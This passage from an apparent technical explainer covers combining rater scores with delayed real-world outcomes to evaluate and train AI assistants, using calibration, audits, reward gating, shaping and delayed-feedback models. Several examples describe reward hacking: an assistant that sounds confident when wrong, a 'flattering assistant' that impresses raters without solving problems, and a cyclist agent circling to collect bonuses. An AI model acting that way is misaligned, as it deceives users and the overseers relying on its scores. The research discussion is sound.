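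### From ratings to chances of success

A single weight stretches or shrinks a whole rating scale by the same factor, so it can't correct uneven distortions. A scale may rank conversations well even if its numbers mean little. For example, the step from 4 to 5 may reflect a large improvement and the step from 2 to 3 none. Calibration corrects this by replacing each rating with the success rate of the conversations that received it.

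A common method is isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher rating never means a lower chance of success. Suppose the raters had scored the first month's 2,000 labelled conversations from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Conversations | Stayed solved | Observed rate | Calibrated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 150 | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 200 | 90 | 45% | 48% |
| 4 | 500 | 360 | 72% | 72% |
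| 5 | 800 | 680 | 85% | 85% |

The observed rates rise with the rating except between 2 and 3. Isotonic regression pools these two groups and gives both their joint rate, 240 of 500, or 48%. If the pooled rate were still out of order with a neighbouring group, the method would pool that group too. The overall average stays at 66% because pooling only redistributes successes between the pooled groups.

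The company can then use the calibrated rates as predictions in the formula above. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) proves that in large samples no other map that preserves the order of the ratings gives a smaller variance. It also shows that calibrating with a straight line is equivalent to PPI++. When ratings have only two values, all these methods give nearly the same result. For the first month's verdicts, the best λ was 0.44, close to the 0.45 difference between the calibrated rates of 75% and 30%.

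The assumption that higher ratings go with better outcomes can fail. If the assistant learns to sound certain when it is wrong, some of its worst answers may get the highest ratings, and isotonic regression will pool them with good answers instead of scoring them lower. For ratings outside the range in the labelled sample, it repeats the value at the nearest end of that range.

Adding a covariate, such as reply length, can correct errors that come from predicting outcomes from ratings alone. Suppose raters favour long replies, so that among conversations rated 4, those with short replies stay solved more often than those with long ones. A map from ratings alone gives all of these conversations a 72% chance of staying solved, but one that also uses length can predict a higher chance for short replies and a lower one for long replies. This matters most when a new version writes longer replies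 than the old one, because the extra length would raise its ratings without any improvement.

### Calibrating a cheap judge against an expensive one

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested these ideas on language models. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and had five policies answer each one:

- a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with a standard instruction
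- a clone of the base policy with a different random seed
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- the base model with a different instruction
- a deliberately unhelpful policy that gave poor and confusing answers

GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer, both scored every answer. Landesberg and Narayan treated the GPT-5 scores as the truth and used only some of those for the base policy to calibrate the cheap scores. Their preferred method first combines the cheap score and the answer's length into one index, then applies isotonic regression to the index. They applied the calibration to all five policies and repeated the exercise 50 times for each combination of sample size and share of GPT-5 scores used.

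With all the prompts and GPT-5 scores for 5% of them (about 250), the method ordered 99% of pairs of policies correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of scoring everything with GPT-5. Averaged over all sample sizes and label shares from 5% to 100%, it ordered 94% correctly, compared with 92% for calibration without length and 91% for the raw cheap scores. Calibration therefore improved the ranking only a little. The ranking was not very hard, because four of the ten pairs formed by the five policies included the one designed to be bad.

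Calibration made a much bigger difference to the estimates of how good each policy was. With the unhelpful policy excluded, the typical error fell from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% intervals based on raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, because thousands of scores gave a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

Even after calibration, the intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time if the analysis treated the calibration as exact. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, about 90% of the uncertainty came from the calibration. Landesberg and Narayan raised coverage to about 95% by adding the average remaining error in the labelled sample to the estimate, as in prediction-powered inference, and by refitting the calibration on many random resamples of the data.

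GPT-5 serves as the "oracle" in this experiment, but its score is itself a rating and is available immediately. GPT-5 may also favor the same kinds of answers as GPT-4.1 nano, since both are OpenAI language models scoring the same text. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred expensive ratings can correct thousands of cheap ones, but it doesn't test whether either kind of rating predicts what happens to the user. With real outcomes, the correlation would probably be lower, and the company would need more labels.

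### Checking whether the calibration still holds

Reusing a calibration learned on one version of the assistant assumes that a given rating means the same chance of success for the next version. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed an alternative for medical tests in 1978. Applied to ratings, it assumes that the rates at which raters misjudge solved and unsolved problems each stay the same.

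These assumptions sound alike but can lead to very different answers. In the first month, raters approved 91% of the conversations that stayed solved and 59% of those that did not. If they approve 86% of a new version's conversations, the Rogan–Gladen method looks for the success rate p at which

0.91p + 0.59(1 − p) = 0.86

Using unrounded figures, p is 85%. Calibration gives the 69% calculated earlier for the same share of approvals.

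Landesberg and Narayan compared calibration with the Rogan–Gladen method on 9,999 preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. When the calibration sample had the same mix of wins and losses as the test data, calibration was more precise, with intervals about a ninth as wide. They then deliberately used a calibration sample in which the first answer won 30% of the time, compared with about 51% in the test data. Calibration's estimate was then 14 points too low, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed almost unbiased.

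Ratings alone can't show which assumption is right for a new version, so the company needs some outcomes from that version. Landesberg and Narayan propose a transport audit. It checks whether the calibrated predictions are right on average under the new policy π′:

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0 under π′

They suggest collecting 50 to 200 labels for each policy and averaging the differences between the labels and the predictions. If the average is clearly different from zero, the team should recalibrate or stop reporting how good the policy is. In their experiment, the clone, the larger model and the base model with a different instruction all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average difference of −0.31, meaning its calibrated scores were 31 points too high on a 100-point scale. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini also rated its own answers too high, by 6.5 points.

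An audit of 200 outcomes can catch a large error, but passing it is only weak evidence that the predictions are accurate. For the earlier version of the support assistant that sounded more certain, the calibrated prediction was 4.3 points too high, enough to make a fall in the success rate look like a rise. The audit would probably miss this error because its margin of error on the average difference between predictions and outcomes is about 6 points. The company would need about 900 outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting it. The audit can also miss errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high for billing disputes and too low for password problems. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separate groups and score ranges where this matters, which requires more outcomes.

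### Which cases to follow up

If the company can afford only 2,000 follow-ups, picking conversations at random is the safest choice, but some outcomes are more informative than others. Suppose half of the conversations are about passwords, where 96% of problems stay solved, and half are about billing disputes, where 50% do. The company would be right 96% of the time if it predicted that a password problem would stay solved, so following up many of them teaches it little.

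Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose cases by how uncertain the prediction is. Each case i gets a probability πᵢ of a follow-up, in proportion to the expected size of the prediction's error. They then give each measured error a weight of 1/πᵢ:

estimate = average over all cases of [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × (1/πᵢ if followed up, 0 if not)]

An error found in a case that had a 10% chance of a follow-up counts ten times, because on average it represents ten such cases. In the example, the best split is about 560 password problems and 1,440 billing disputes. This split needs about 16% fewer outcomes than random selection to reach the same precision. Without the weights, the success rate estimated from those 2,000 conversations would be 63%, while the true rate is 73%.

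Zrnic and Candès's method needed about 25% fewer labels than random selection in a survey of political opinions, 20% to 25% fewer in a study of proteins, and over 60% fewer in an analysis of age and income in census data. The method can backfire when the model is confident about a case but wrong, because πᵢ is then tiny and a single error gets an enormous weight. They therefore mix in some random selection, so that every case has a reasonable chance of a follow-up. Even so, when they trained the survey model on only ten examples and never updated it, the method did worse than random selection.

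### Outcomes that exist only because someone acted

In these methods, the company decides whose outcome to measure and knows the probability of measuring each one. But often an earlier decision determines which outcomes exist, a difficulty called the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial. In medicine, a patient's diagnosis may be certain only if a doctor ordered the definitive test, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that doctors order tests partly because of information not included in a prediction model's inputs.

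The same can happen in customer support. Suppose 1,000 conversations all have a predicted success rate of 70%. In 400 of them, staff take over from the assistant because the customer sounds confused, which the records don't show. If the assistant had finished those conversations alone, 40% of the problems would have stayed solved. It finishes the other 600 alone, and 80% of those problems stay solved. The assistant's true success rate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 80% = 64%, but the company sees outcomes only for the 600. It concludes that its predictions are 10 points too low and raises its estimate to 80%, when it should have lowered it to 64%.

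More data of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the 80% figure. Song and colleagues confirmed in their housing data that every method they tried, including the plain average of the known outcomes, was biased when the chance of seeing an outcome depended on the outcome itself.

If staff had acted only on recorded information and had left some conversations of every type alone, the company could correct the estimate by weighting, as in active sampling. Otherwise it can only calculate a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows for decisions by people who saw more than the records contain. The 400 missing outcomes could all have been failures or all successes, so the true success rate is between 48% and 88%.

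A model's decisions can also cause outcomes to be missing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a lender or school that accepts only applicants who score above a threshold and sees outcomes only for them. If the model underrates a group so badly that it rejects everyone in it, there are no outcomes from that group to correct the error.

The company could fill the gap by leaving a small random share of confused customers with the assistant, but it would then fail some customers it could have helped. In medicine, that harm can be far too great. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For the other patients, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. Those guesses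 are also ratings, and there are no observed outcomes for these patients to check them against.

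## How should ratings and outcomes be combined in one reward?

Outcomes can correct the average of many ratings, but a team with both signals often needs a single number, either for deciding whether to launch a new version or for training the next one. The simplest combination is a weighted average. The rating's weight should depend on how closely the rating follows the outcome and how noisy the outcome is, and there is a formula for calculating it when judging experiments.

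### The best weights for an experiment

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers experiments that measure both a sensitive proxy and the outcome itself, which is usually too noisy to show an effect. As before, α is a change's true effect on the proxy and β its true effect on the outcome. The experiment gives estimates of both, and the company blends them:

blend = w × (estimate of α) + (1 − w) × (estimate of β)

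It launches the change if the blend is more than z standard errors above zero. The best w is the one that gives the largest average gain in the outcome, counting a change that the company doesn't launch as zero. The calculation needs four quantities:

- Σ describes the true effects across past experiments: how much they vary on each metric and how closely the two move together.
- Γ is the part of Σ that involves the outcome. It contains the covariance between α and β, and the variance of β.
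- Ω describes the noise in individual users' data. An estimated effect is the difference between two averages of n users each, so its noise is 2Ω/n.
- z sets how strict the launch test is. At 1.645, a change that affects neither metric passes 5% of the time.

If true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the average gain is

average gain = [Cov(blend, β) / SD(blend)] × φ(z√q)

Here q is the share of the blend's variance that comes from noise, and φ is the height of the normal curve. The first factor is large when the blend follows the true outcome effect closely. The second shrinks as noise grows, because a noisier blend has to clear a higher bar. Setting the derivative with respect to the weights to zero gives

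weights ∝ [Σ + (1 + z² / (1 − z²q)) × 2Ω/n]⁻¹ Γ

In a large experiment q is close to zero, which leaves Chou's rule:

weights ∝ [Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n]⁻¹ Γ

The last step is to scale the weights to add up to 1. The rule works like a regression that predicts the true outcome effect from both metrics, with a penalty on noisy ones. As n grows, the penalty disappears and all the weight moves to the outcome.

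In Chou's simulation, the true effects on the proxy have a variance of 1 and those on the outcome have a variance of 0.01, with a covariance of 0.08 (a correlation of 0.8). The noise variances are 25 for the proxy and 16 for the outcome, with a covariance of 8. With 5,000 users per arm, the matrix in brackets is [[1.037, 0.092], [0.092, 0.034]], and solving for the weights gives 37% for the proxy and 63% for the outcome.

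| Users per arm | Weight on proxy | Weight on outcome | Weight on proxy in standardised units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 63% | 85% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 89% | 56% |

The last column shows that the percentages depend on the units. True effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the outcome, so even a small weight on the proxy changes the blend a lot. If analysts first divide each metric by the standard deviation of its true effects, the proxy's weight at 20,000 users rises from 11% to 56%, but the company makes the same decisions. A weight of "11% on ratings" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the metrics were scaled.

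Chou applied the rule to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment arms, using clicks as the proxy and a later measure, which Chou calls plays, as the outcome. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks and only about 25% on plays. At the median size of 5 million users per arm, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. It used clicks alone below about 2 million users and put about 90% of the weight on plays at 25 million. According to the fitted model, the blend performed better than either metric alone at every size, and clicks alone performed better than plays alone even in the largest tests.

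When the two metrics disagree, the rule lets a strong result on one outweigh a weak result on the other. Suppose the outcome in the simulation appears to fall by 0.1, which is as large as a typical true effect. With 5,000 users per arm, the company would still launch the change if the proxy rose by at least 0.5. The standard error on the outcome is 0.08, so the fall could easily be chance. With 20,000 users per arm, the same fall is more credible, so the proxy would have to rise by 1.3.

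The blend can still approve changes that have no effect on the outcome. In the simulation, a test based only on the proxy would approve about 28% of such changes with 1,000 users per arm and 45% with 20,000, because a larger experiment also detects effects on the proxy that don't carry over to the outcome. The blend would approve 28% with 1,000 users per arm and 21% with 20,000.

Chou's rule is for making decisions about experiments and doesn't specify how to reward a single answer. It also assumes that nobody is gaming the proxy. Its estimate of Σ comes from changes that product teams made for ordinary reasons, whereas training a policy on the blend would push it toward answers that raise the proxy by any available means.

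### Adding the two scores

Developers often compute the reward for each output as a weighted sum of a rating and an outcome. The effect of the weights depends on the training method. A common method for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

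Most experiments with combined rewards use mathematics or code, because a program can check every answer within seconds. The check takes the place of the outcome, and a reward model's score takes the place of the rating. Suppose a policy writes four changes for the same bug report:

| Change | Tests | Rating (0 to 10) | Plain sum | Sum after normalising each score | Outcome gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
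| A | Pass (1) | 2 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| B | Pass (1) | 6 | 7 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| C | Fail (0) | 9 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| D | Fail (0) | 1 | 1 | −2.09 | −0.05 |

The plain sum gives the highest reward to C, which fails the tests. The two scores have equal weights, but the ratings range over 8 points and the test results over 1, so the ratings determine the order. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, describes how a component with high variance can dominate the reward whatever its nominal weight.

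A term's weight can also have no effect. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that only terms that vary within a group affect the advantage. If all four changes passed the tests, the ratings alone would determine the advantage, even if the developers had given the tests 90% of the weight.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward within the group before adding them. This also preserves the difference between passing one check and passing both, which ordinary GRPO can lose. Suppose each group has two answers, scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both groups. Normalising first gives −1 and 1 in the first group and −2 and 2 in the second. A final rescaling across all the prompts in the batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers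 add rewards. In a task where a model had to call software tools, the method improved both the format and the correctness of its calls.

In the table, normalising moves B to the top, but C still ranks above A. Adding the two scores exchanges rating points for outcome points at a fixed rate, so a high enough rating can always make up for a failed outcome. That is reasonable if the outcome is unreliable, for example because one of the tests fails at random, but harmful if the tests are right and C only looks convincing.

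### Letting the outcome act as a gate

The last column of the table comes from a rule in which no rating can lift a failed answer above one that passed. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version HERO. It works like this:

1. Check every answer to a prompt and divide the group into passed and failed answers.
2. Within each of these two sets, rescale the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.
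3. Map the passed answers to rewards from 0.95 to 1.05 and the failed ones to rewards from −0.05 to 0.05.
4. Give more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, since the answers there probably differ more in quality.

The ratings determine the ranking only among answers with the same test result. This ranking still matters because when all the answers pass or all fail, a reward based on the test alone provides no training signal.

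Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They tested it on four sets of similar problems and on HardVerify-Math, which has 250 problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. For HardVerify-Math, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference solution.

| Training reward | Easy to check (% correct) | HardVerify-Math (% correct) |
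|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Automatic check only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, 10% weight on the check | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, 50% weight on the check | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, 90% weight on the check | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

None of the weighted sums did much better than the check alone. Step 4 accounts for part of HERO's advantage, but even without it HERO scored 60.8 and 69.4, well above the weighted sums.

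The ratings helped most among answers that the checker had failed. When Tao and colleagues used them only among those answers, the HardVerify-Math score rose from 62.2 to 68.4, compared with 65.2 when they used them only among the passed answers. This is probably because the checker rejects some correct answers. On 750 answers to hard problems, it accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68% of the right ones. Some of the failed answers were therefore correct, and the reward model could rank them above the others.

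The 12-point lead on HardVerify-Math is less certain than it looks. With 250 problems, each score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. When Tao and colleagues repeated the training with another model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO scored 28.4 on the same test, below the 31.6 for the check alone, but it did better on a second set of hard problems. The gain also shrank when they trained Qwen on problems that the checker handled badly. HERO then scored 59.0 on HardVerify-Math, about the same as the reward model alone.

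Other gates give ratings less influence or use them differently. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a learned model's scores for each reasoning step only when every answer in the group fails the check. That happens often on hard problems. If a policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem and writes eight answers, all eight fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸). A model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 46% of the problems in a standard training set, and still got none on 40% after a full pass through the data. With VeriGate, average accuracy on six tests was about 20% higher than with the check alone for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% higher for one with 7 billion.

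*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) instead penalises answers that pass an automatic check but score below a threshold on a reward model. The check tested whether a company assistant's answers obeyed instructions, but an answer can obey every instruction and still be poor. The threshold that worked best was set separately for each prompt, as the average score of eight answers from a much larger model. A fixed threshold would unfairly penalise answers to hard questions, because a rating of 6 may be poor for an easy question and excellent for a hard one.

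A gate is less attractive for the support assistant because the outcome is so noisy. Suppose a good reply has an 80% chance of keeping the problem solved and a mediocre one has a 60% chance. If the company tries each on a similar customer, exactly one will succeed in 44% of cases, and in 27% of those it will be the mediocre one. In those cases, HERO would score the better reply far below the worse one, however much the raters preferred it. These mistakes average out over many conversations, since the good reply still succeeds more often. But the company wanted the ratings partly to reduce that noise, and a gate prevents that.

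### Using ratings only as guidance along the way

With a gate, the rating slightly affects which answer is best. Potential-based shaping uses the rating only to speed up learning, without changing which answer is best. It applies to tasks with several steps, such as a long support conversation in which the outcome arrives only after the last reply. Rating each step could give the policy an early signal of whether it is making progress.

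The obvious method, adding a bonus for each step that looks good, may let the policy collect bonuses without finishing the task. Klassen's (2016) lecture on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a case from 1998 in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles near the starting point, collecting the bonus during the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

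Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a bonus that doesn't have this problem. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), the potential, which says how promising the state looks. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ discounts later steps, as before. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs the same amount, apart from discounting. Over a whole episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, the terms in between cancel:

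total bonus = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If developers set the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the episode started but not on what the policy did. Every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

Take two support conversations without discounting, where Φ is a rater's estimate, at each point, of the chance that the problem will be solved:

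| | Start | After first reply | After second reply | End | Total bonus | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant: rating | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | | | |
| Careful assistant: bonus | | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.80 | −0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Flattering assistant: rating | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | | | |
| Flattering assistant: bonus | | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.95 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

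The flattering assistant gains reward early by impressing the rater but loses it all at the end, so the outcome decides when the two disagree. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that this holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, as long as it is zero at the end. Otherwise, the final rating stays in the total, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the best policy can change. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other bonus of this type can change the best policy in some environment, so developers would need to know more about the task to rule that out.

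The ratings give the learner a head start. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several simple learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the learner's initial estimate of how good each state is. If that estimate is good, the learner has less to learn. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions against assuming this equivalence holds for neural networks.

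A bad potential can also make learning harder, even though the best policy hasn't changed. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses an agent that must walk to a goal and avoid lava. The potential is negative and rises to zero at the goal. It must also be zero in the lava, because falling in ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step forward therefore earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5. The total bonus is the same whether an episode ends at the goal or in the lava, so only the task's own reward distinguishes success from failure. A policy that has not yet learned to look far ahead can be drawn to the lava by its larger immediate bonus.

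Shaping can't help choose between answers in a one-step task, which is how most reward learning treats a prompt and its answer. The only state before the answer is the prompt X, and the episode then ends with a potential of zero, so the bonus is −Φ(X) for every possible answer. It therefore cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

A developer might want the potential to depend on the answer as well. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the potential must then be removed from the values the model finally learns, or the best policy may change. Once it is removed, the rating again has no effect on the final choice. A developer can also treat each word of an answer as a step and rate the unfinished text. This may speed up learning, but a method that gives the whole answer one total reward, as GRPO does, would still add the same constant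 to every answer.

Shaping also can't replace missing outcomes. In the support example, 98,000 of the 100,000 conversations have no 30-day record. With no outcome to add, each one's shaped total would be −Φ(s₀), whatever the assistant said. As Bahrpeyma points out, RLHF doesn't have the protection that shaping offers, because its reward model replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it.

### Treating both signals as evidence

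A weighted sum treats ratings and outcomes as parts of what the developers want. One can also treat them as two clues to a single hidden reward and ask which reward would best explain both. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, do this for many kinds of human feedback, from comparing two robot movements to switching the robot off. They model each as a choice between options, where people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher reward r:

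P(choice | r) = exp(k × r(choice)) / Σ exp(k × r(option))

The sum runs over all the options the person had. The number k measures how reliable the feedback is. At k = 0 people choose at random, and when k is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options and k = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. To combine several pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, each with its own k, and use Bayes' rule to work out which rewards are likely.

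A 30-day record isn't anyone's choice, so it needs its own formula, but it can enter the same product. Suppose half of the assistant's replies are good and half are bad. Problems stay solved after 90% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, while raters approve 90% of good replies and 60% of bad ones. Now a rater approves a reply, but the problem comes back. The odds that the reply was good are

(0.90 / 0.60) × (0.10 / 0.60) = 0.25

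or a 20% chance. The outcome outweighs the rating because it separates good replies from bad ones more clearly. If problems stayed solved after 70% of good replies and 50% of bad ones, the odds would be 0.9, a 47% chance, and the two signals would almost balance. Nobody has to choose a weight, because it follows from how reliable each signal is. The company can estimate that reliability if it has a sample in which it knows which replies were good.

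The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent once the true reward is known, which is often false for ratings. If ten raters approve the reply and the company treats their ratings as independent, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ × 0.167 = 9.6, or a 91% chance that the reply was good. But if all ten approved it because it sounded confident, their ratings provide little more evidence than one. The formula would let a shared mistake outweigh the outcome, and collecting more ratings would make this worse.

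Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, study what to do when two sources each give strong evidence for a different reward. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. At least one of the models used to interpret her behaviour must be wrong, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't reveal this. Suppose ratings imply that a confident tone is worth +5, outcomes imply −5, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The usual calculation gives a combined value of 0 with a standard error of 0.7. The company would conclude that tone doesn't matter, and would be more certain of this than of either original estimate, even though neither source supports it.

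Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the result to become less certain when the sources conflict. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, has three steps:

1. Simulate some behaviour from an agent that follows the first reward and some from an agent that follows the second, in a random mixture.
2. Find a single reward that would explain the mixture.
3. Repeat with other mixtures to get a range of plausible rewards.

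They prove that following any reward in this range does at least as well, by the true reward, as following the worse of the two original rewards. This is the best guarantee possible for this kind of combination, but it doesn't rule out a disastrous assistant if training on ratings alone would produce one.

The range is most useful to an agent that can wait and ask. In a simulated kitchen, one reward favoured cake and the other toast. Both start with dough, so the sensible plan was to make dough and then wait until it was clear what the person wanted. Agents that used the new method were the least likely to let one reward overwhelm the other, although they sometimes did nothing. Adding the two rewards instead gives the agent a single reward to pursue, so it has no doubt about what the person wants.

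A method that preserves uncertainty can also rule out the right answer. In another test, both rewards mildly favoured pasta, but one strongly favoured cake and the other toast. The method ruled out pasta because an agent following either reward would not have made it. A variant that mixes the two rewards feature by feature kept the flour for pasta but was less decisive. These tests used a tiny environment with five features. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that sampling even one plausible reward could take far too much computation in a realistic environment, so the method is not yet a practical way to train a language model.

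Asking for more feedback when sources conflict is easier to apply. Jeon and colleagues show how to calculate which type of feedback would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, and how to account for its cost. In their tests, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later. A support company could make the same calculation for ratings and outcomes. Where the two conflict on confident replies, the company should spend money on following up with more of the customers who received them rather than on more ratings.

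## How can training use outcomes that have not arrived yet?

Following up with customers takes 30 days, and a company may change its assistant several times in that period. The conversations that are most informative about the current version therefore don't have outcomes yet.

### Why a pending outcome is not a failure

Suppose an online shop rewards its assistant when customers buy what it recommends. With the old version 10% of customers eventually buy, and with the new one 12% do. Buyers take 10 days on average to decide under either version, and their delays follow an exponential distribution. The shop compares old conversations from 30 days ago with new ones from 5 days ago:

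| Version | Customers who will ever buy | Share of those who have bought so far | Purchase rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, after 30 days | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| New, after 5 days | 12% | 39% | 4.7% |

If the shop counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a failure, the better version looks half as good as the old one. A policy trained on these labels would revert to its old behaviour.

In customer support, failures can show up before successes because a problem can come back the next day, but the company needs the full 30 days to confirm that it stayed solved. Suppose the problems in 66% of last week's 1,000 conversations will stay solved, and 100 customers have already come back. Counting the other 900 conversations as failures gives an estimated success rate of 0%, and counting them as successes gives 90%. Leaving them out also gives 0%, because all the known outcomes so far are failures.

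### Predicting whether and when

Advertisers have the same difficulty, because a purchase can follow a click by up to a month. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with it by modelling the delay as well as the purchase. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the two parts of the model:

- p is the chance that a person will ever buy. A logistic regression predicts it from features such as the advertising campaign.
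- λ is the rate at which eventual buyers act. The chance that a buyer is still undecided after a days is e^(−λa), and λ also depends on the person's features.

The probability of what the advertiser has seen so far is then

bought after d days: p × λe^(−λd)

not bought after a days: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The second line adds the people who will never buy to those who will buy later. To fit the model, we choose the p and λ that maximize the product of these probabilities over all clicks. A customer of the new version who hasn't bought after 5 days still has a 7.6% chance of buying, compared with 0.7% after 30 days. If the shop knows the delay and all its cases are equally old, the fitted p is the purchase rate so far divided by the share of buyers expected to have bought by then. For the new version, 4.7% divided by 39% gives the correct 12%.

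This correction fails if the new version changes the delay. Suppose 10% of customers still buy eventually, but they take 5 days on average instead of 10. After 5 days, 6.3% have bought, and correcting with the old delay gives an estimate of 16%. The shop could estimate a new delay, but many slow buyers and few fast ones look almost the same in early data. After one day, 1.14% of customers have bought if 12% will eventually buy with an average delay of 10 days, and 1.17% have bought if 24% will eventually buy with an average delay of 20 days. To tell these cases apart, the shop has to follow some of the new version's customers for longer.

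Real delays are also less regular than the exponential curve. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, reports that delays differ between advertisers, change over time and are sometimes very long.

### Updating beliefs as an outcome unfolds

All Chapelle's model learns from a pending case is that the event hasn't happened yet. Some outcomes can be partly observed before they are complete. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) studied podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the outcome was the number of days a listener returned to a show in the 59 days after discovering it. After a week, Spotify has data for seven of those days.

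The task was to find the best of 200 new shows by recommending them and watching what happened. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. The method has three steps:

1. Use older shows to learn how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day.
2. Start each new show with the average pattern as its expected pattern, and update this belief daily as listeners' records grow.
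3. For each recommendation, draw one plausible two-month result at random from the belief about each show, and recommend the show with the highest draw.

The third step is called Thompson sampling. It gives uncertain shows a chance, because their draws vary widely and are sometimes the highest.

With a single early measurement, such as the average number of active days in the first week, the update is

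new estimate = usual total + [Cov(early, total) / (Var(early) + noise / n)] × (early result − usual early result)

Here n is the number of listeners, and the covariance and variance describe differences between shows. Suppose shows average 1 active day per listener in the first week and 3.5 over two months, with a covariance of 0.36, a variance of 0.09 and a noise variance of 2.25. A new show gets 1.4 days in its first week. With 10 listeners, its two-month estimate rises only from 3.5 to 4.0, because the good start may be luck. With 100 listeners it rises to 4.8, and with 10,000 to 5.1. If two-month totals have a standard deviation of 1.5 days between shows, the remaining uncertainty is still 0.9 days with 10,000 listeners, because nobody has observed the later weeks.

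In the Spotify data, eight days of listening explained half of the variation between shows, given enough listeners, and a month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues simulated 180 days of recommendations with real listening records. An algorithm that waited for complete outcomes learned nothing for the first two months. One that used only second-day listening did well for about a month, then kept recommending mediocre shows. The new method performed almost as well as an imaginary algorithm that received every two-month outcome immediately.

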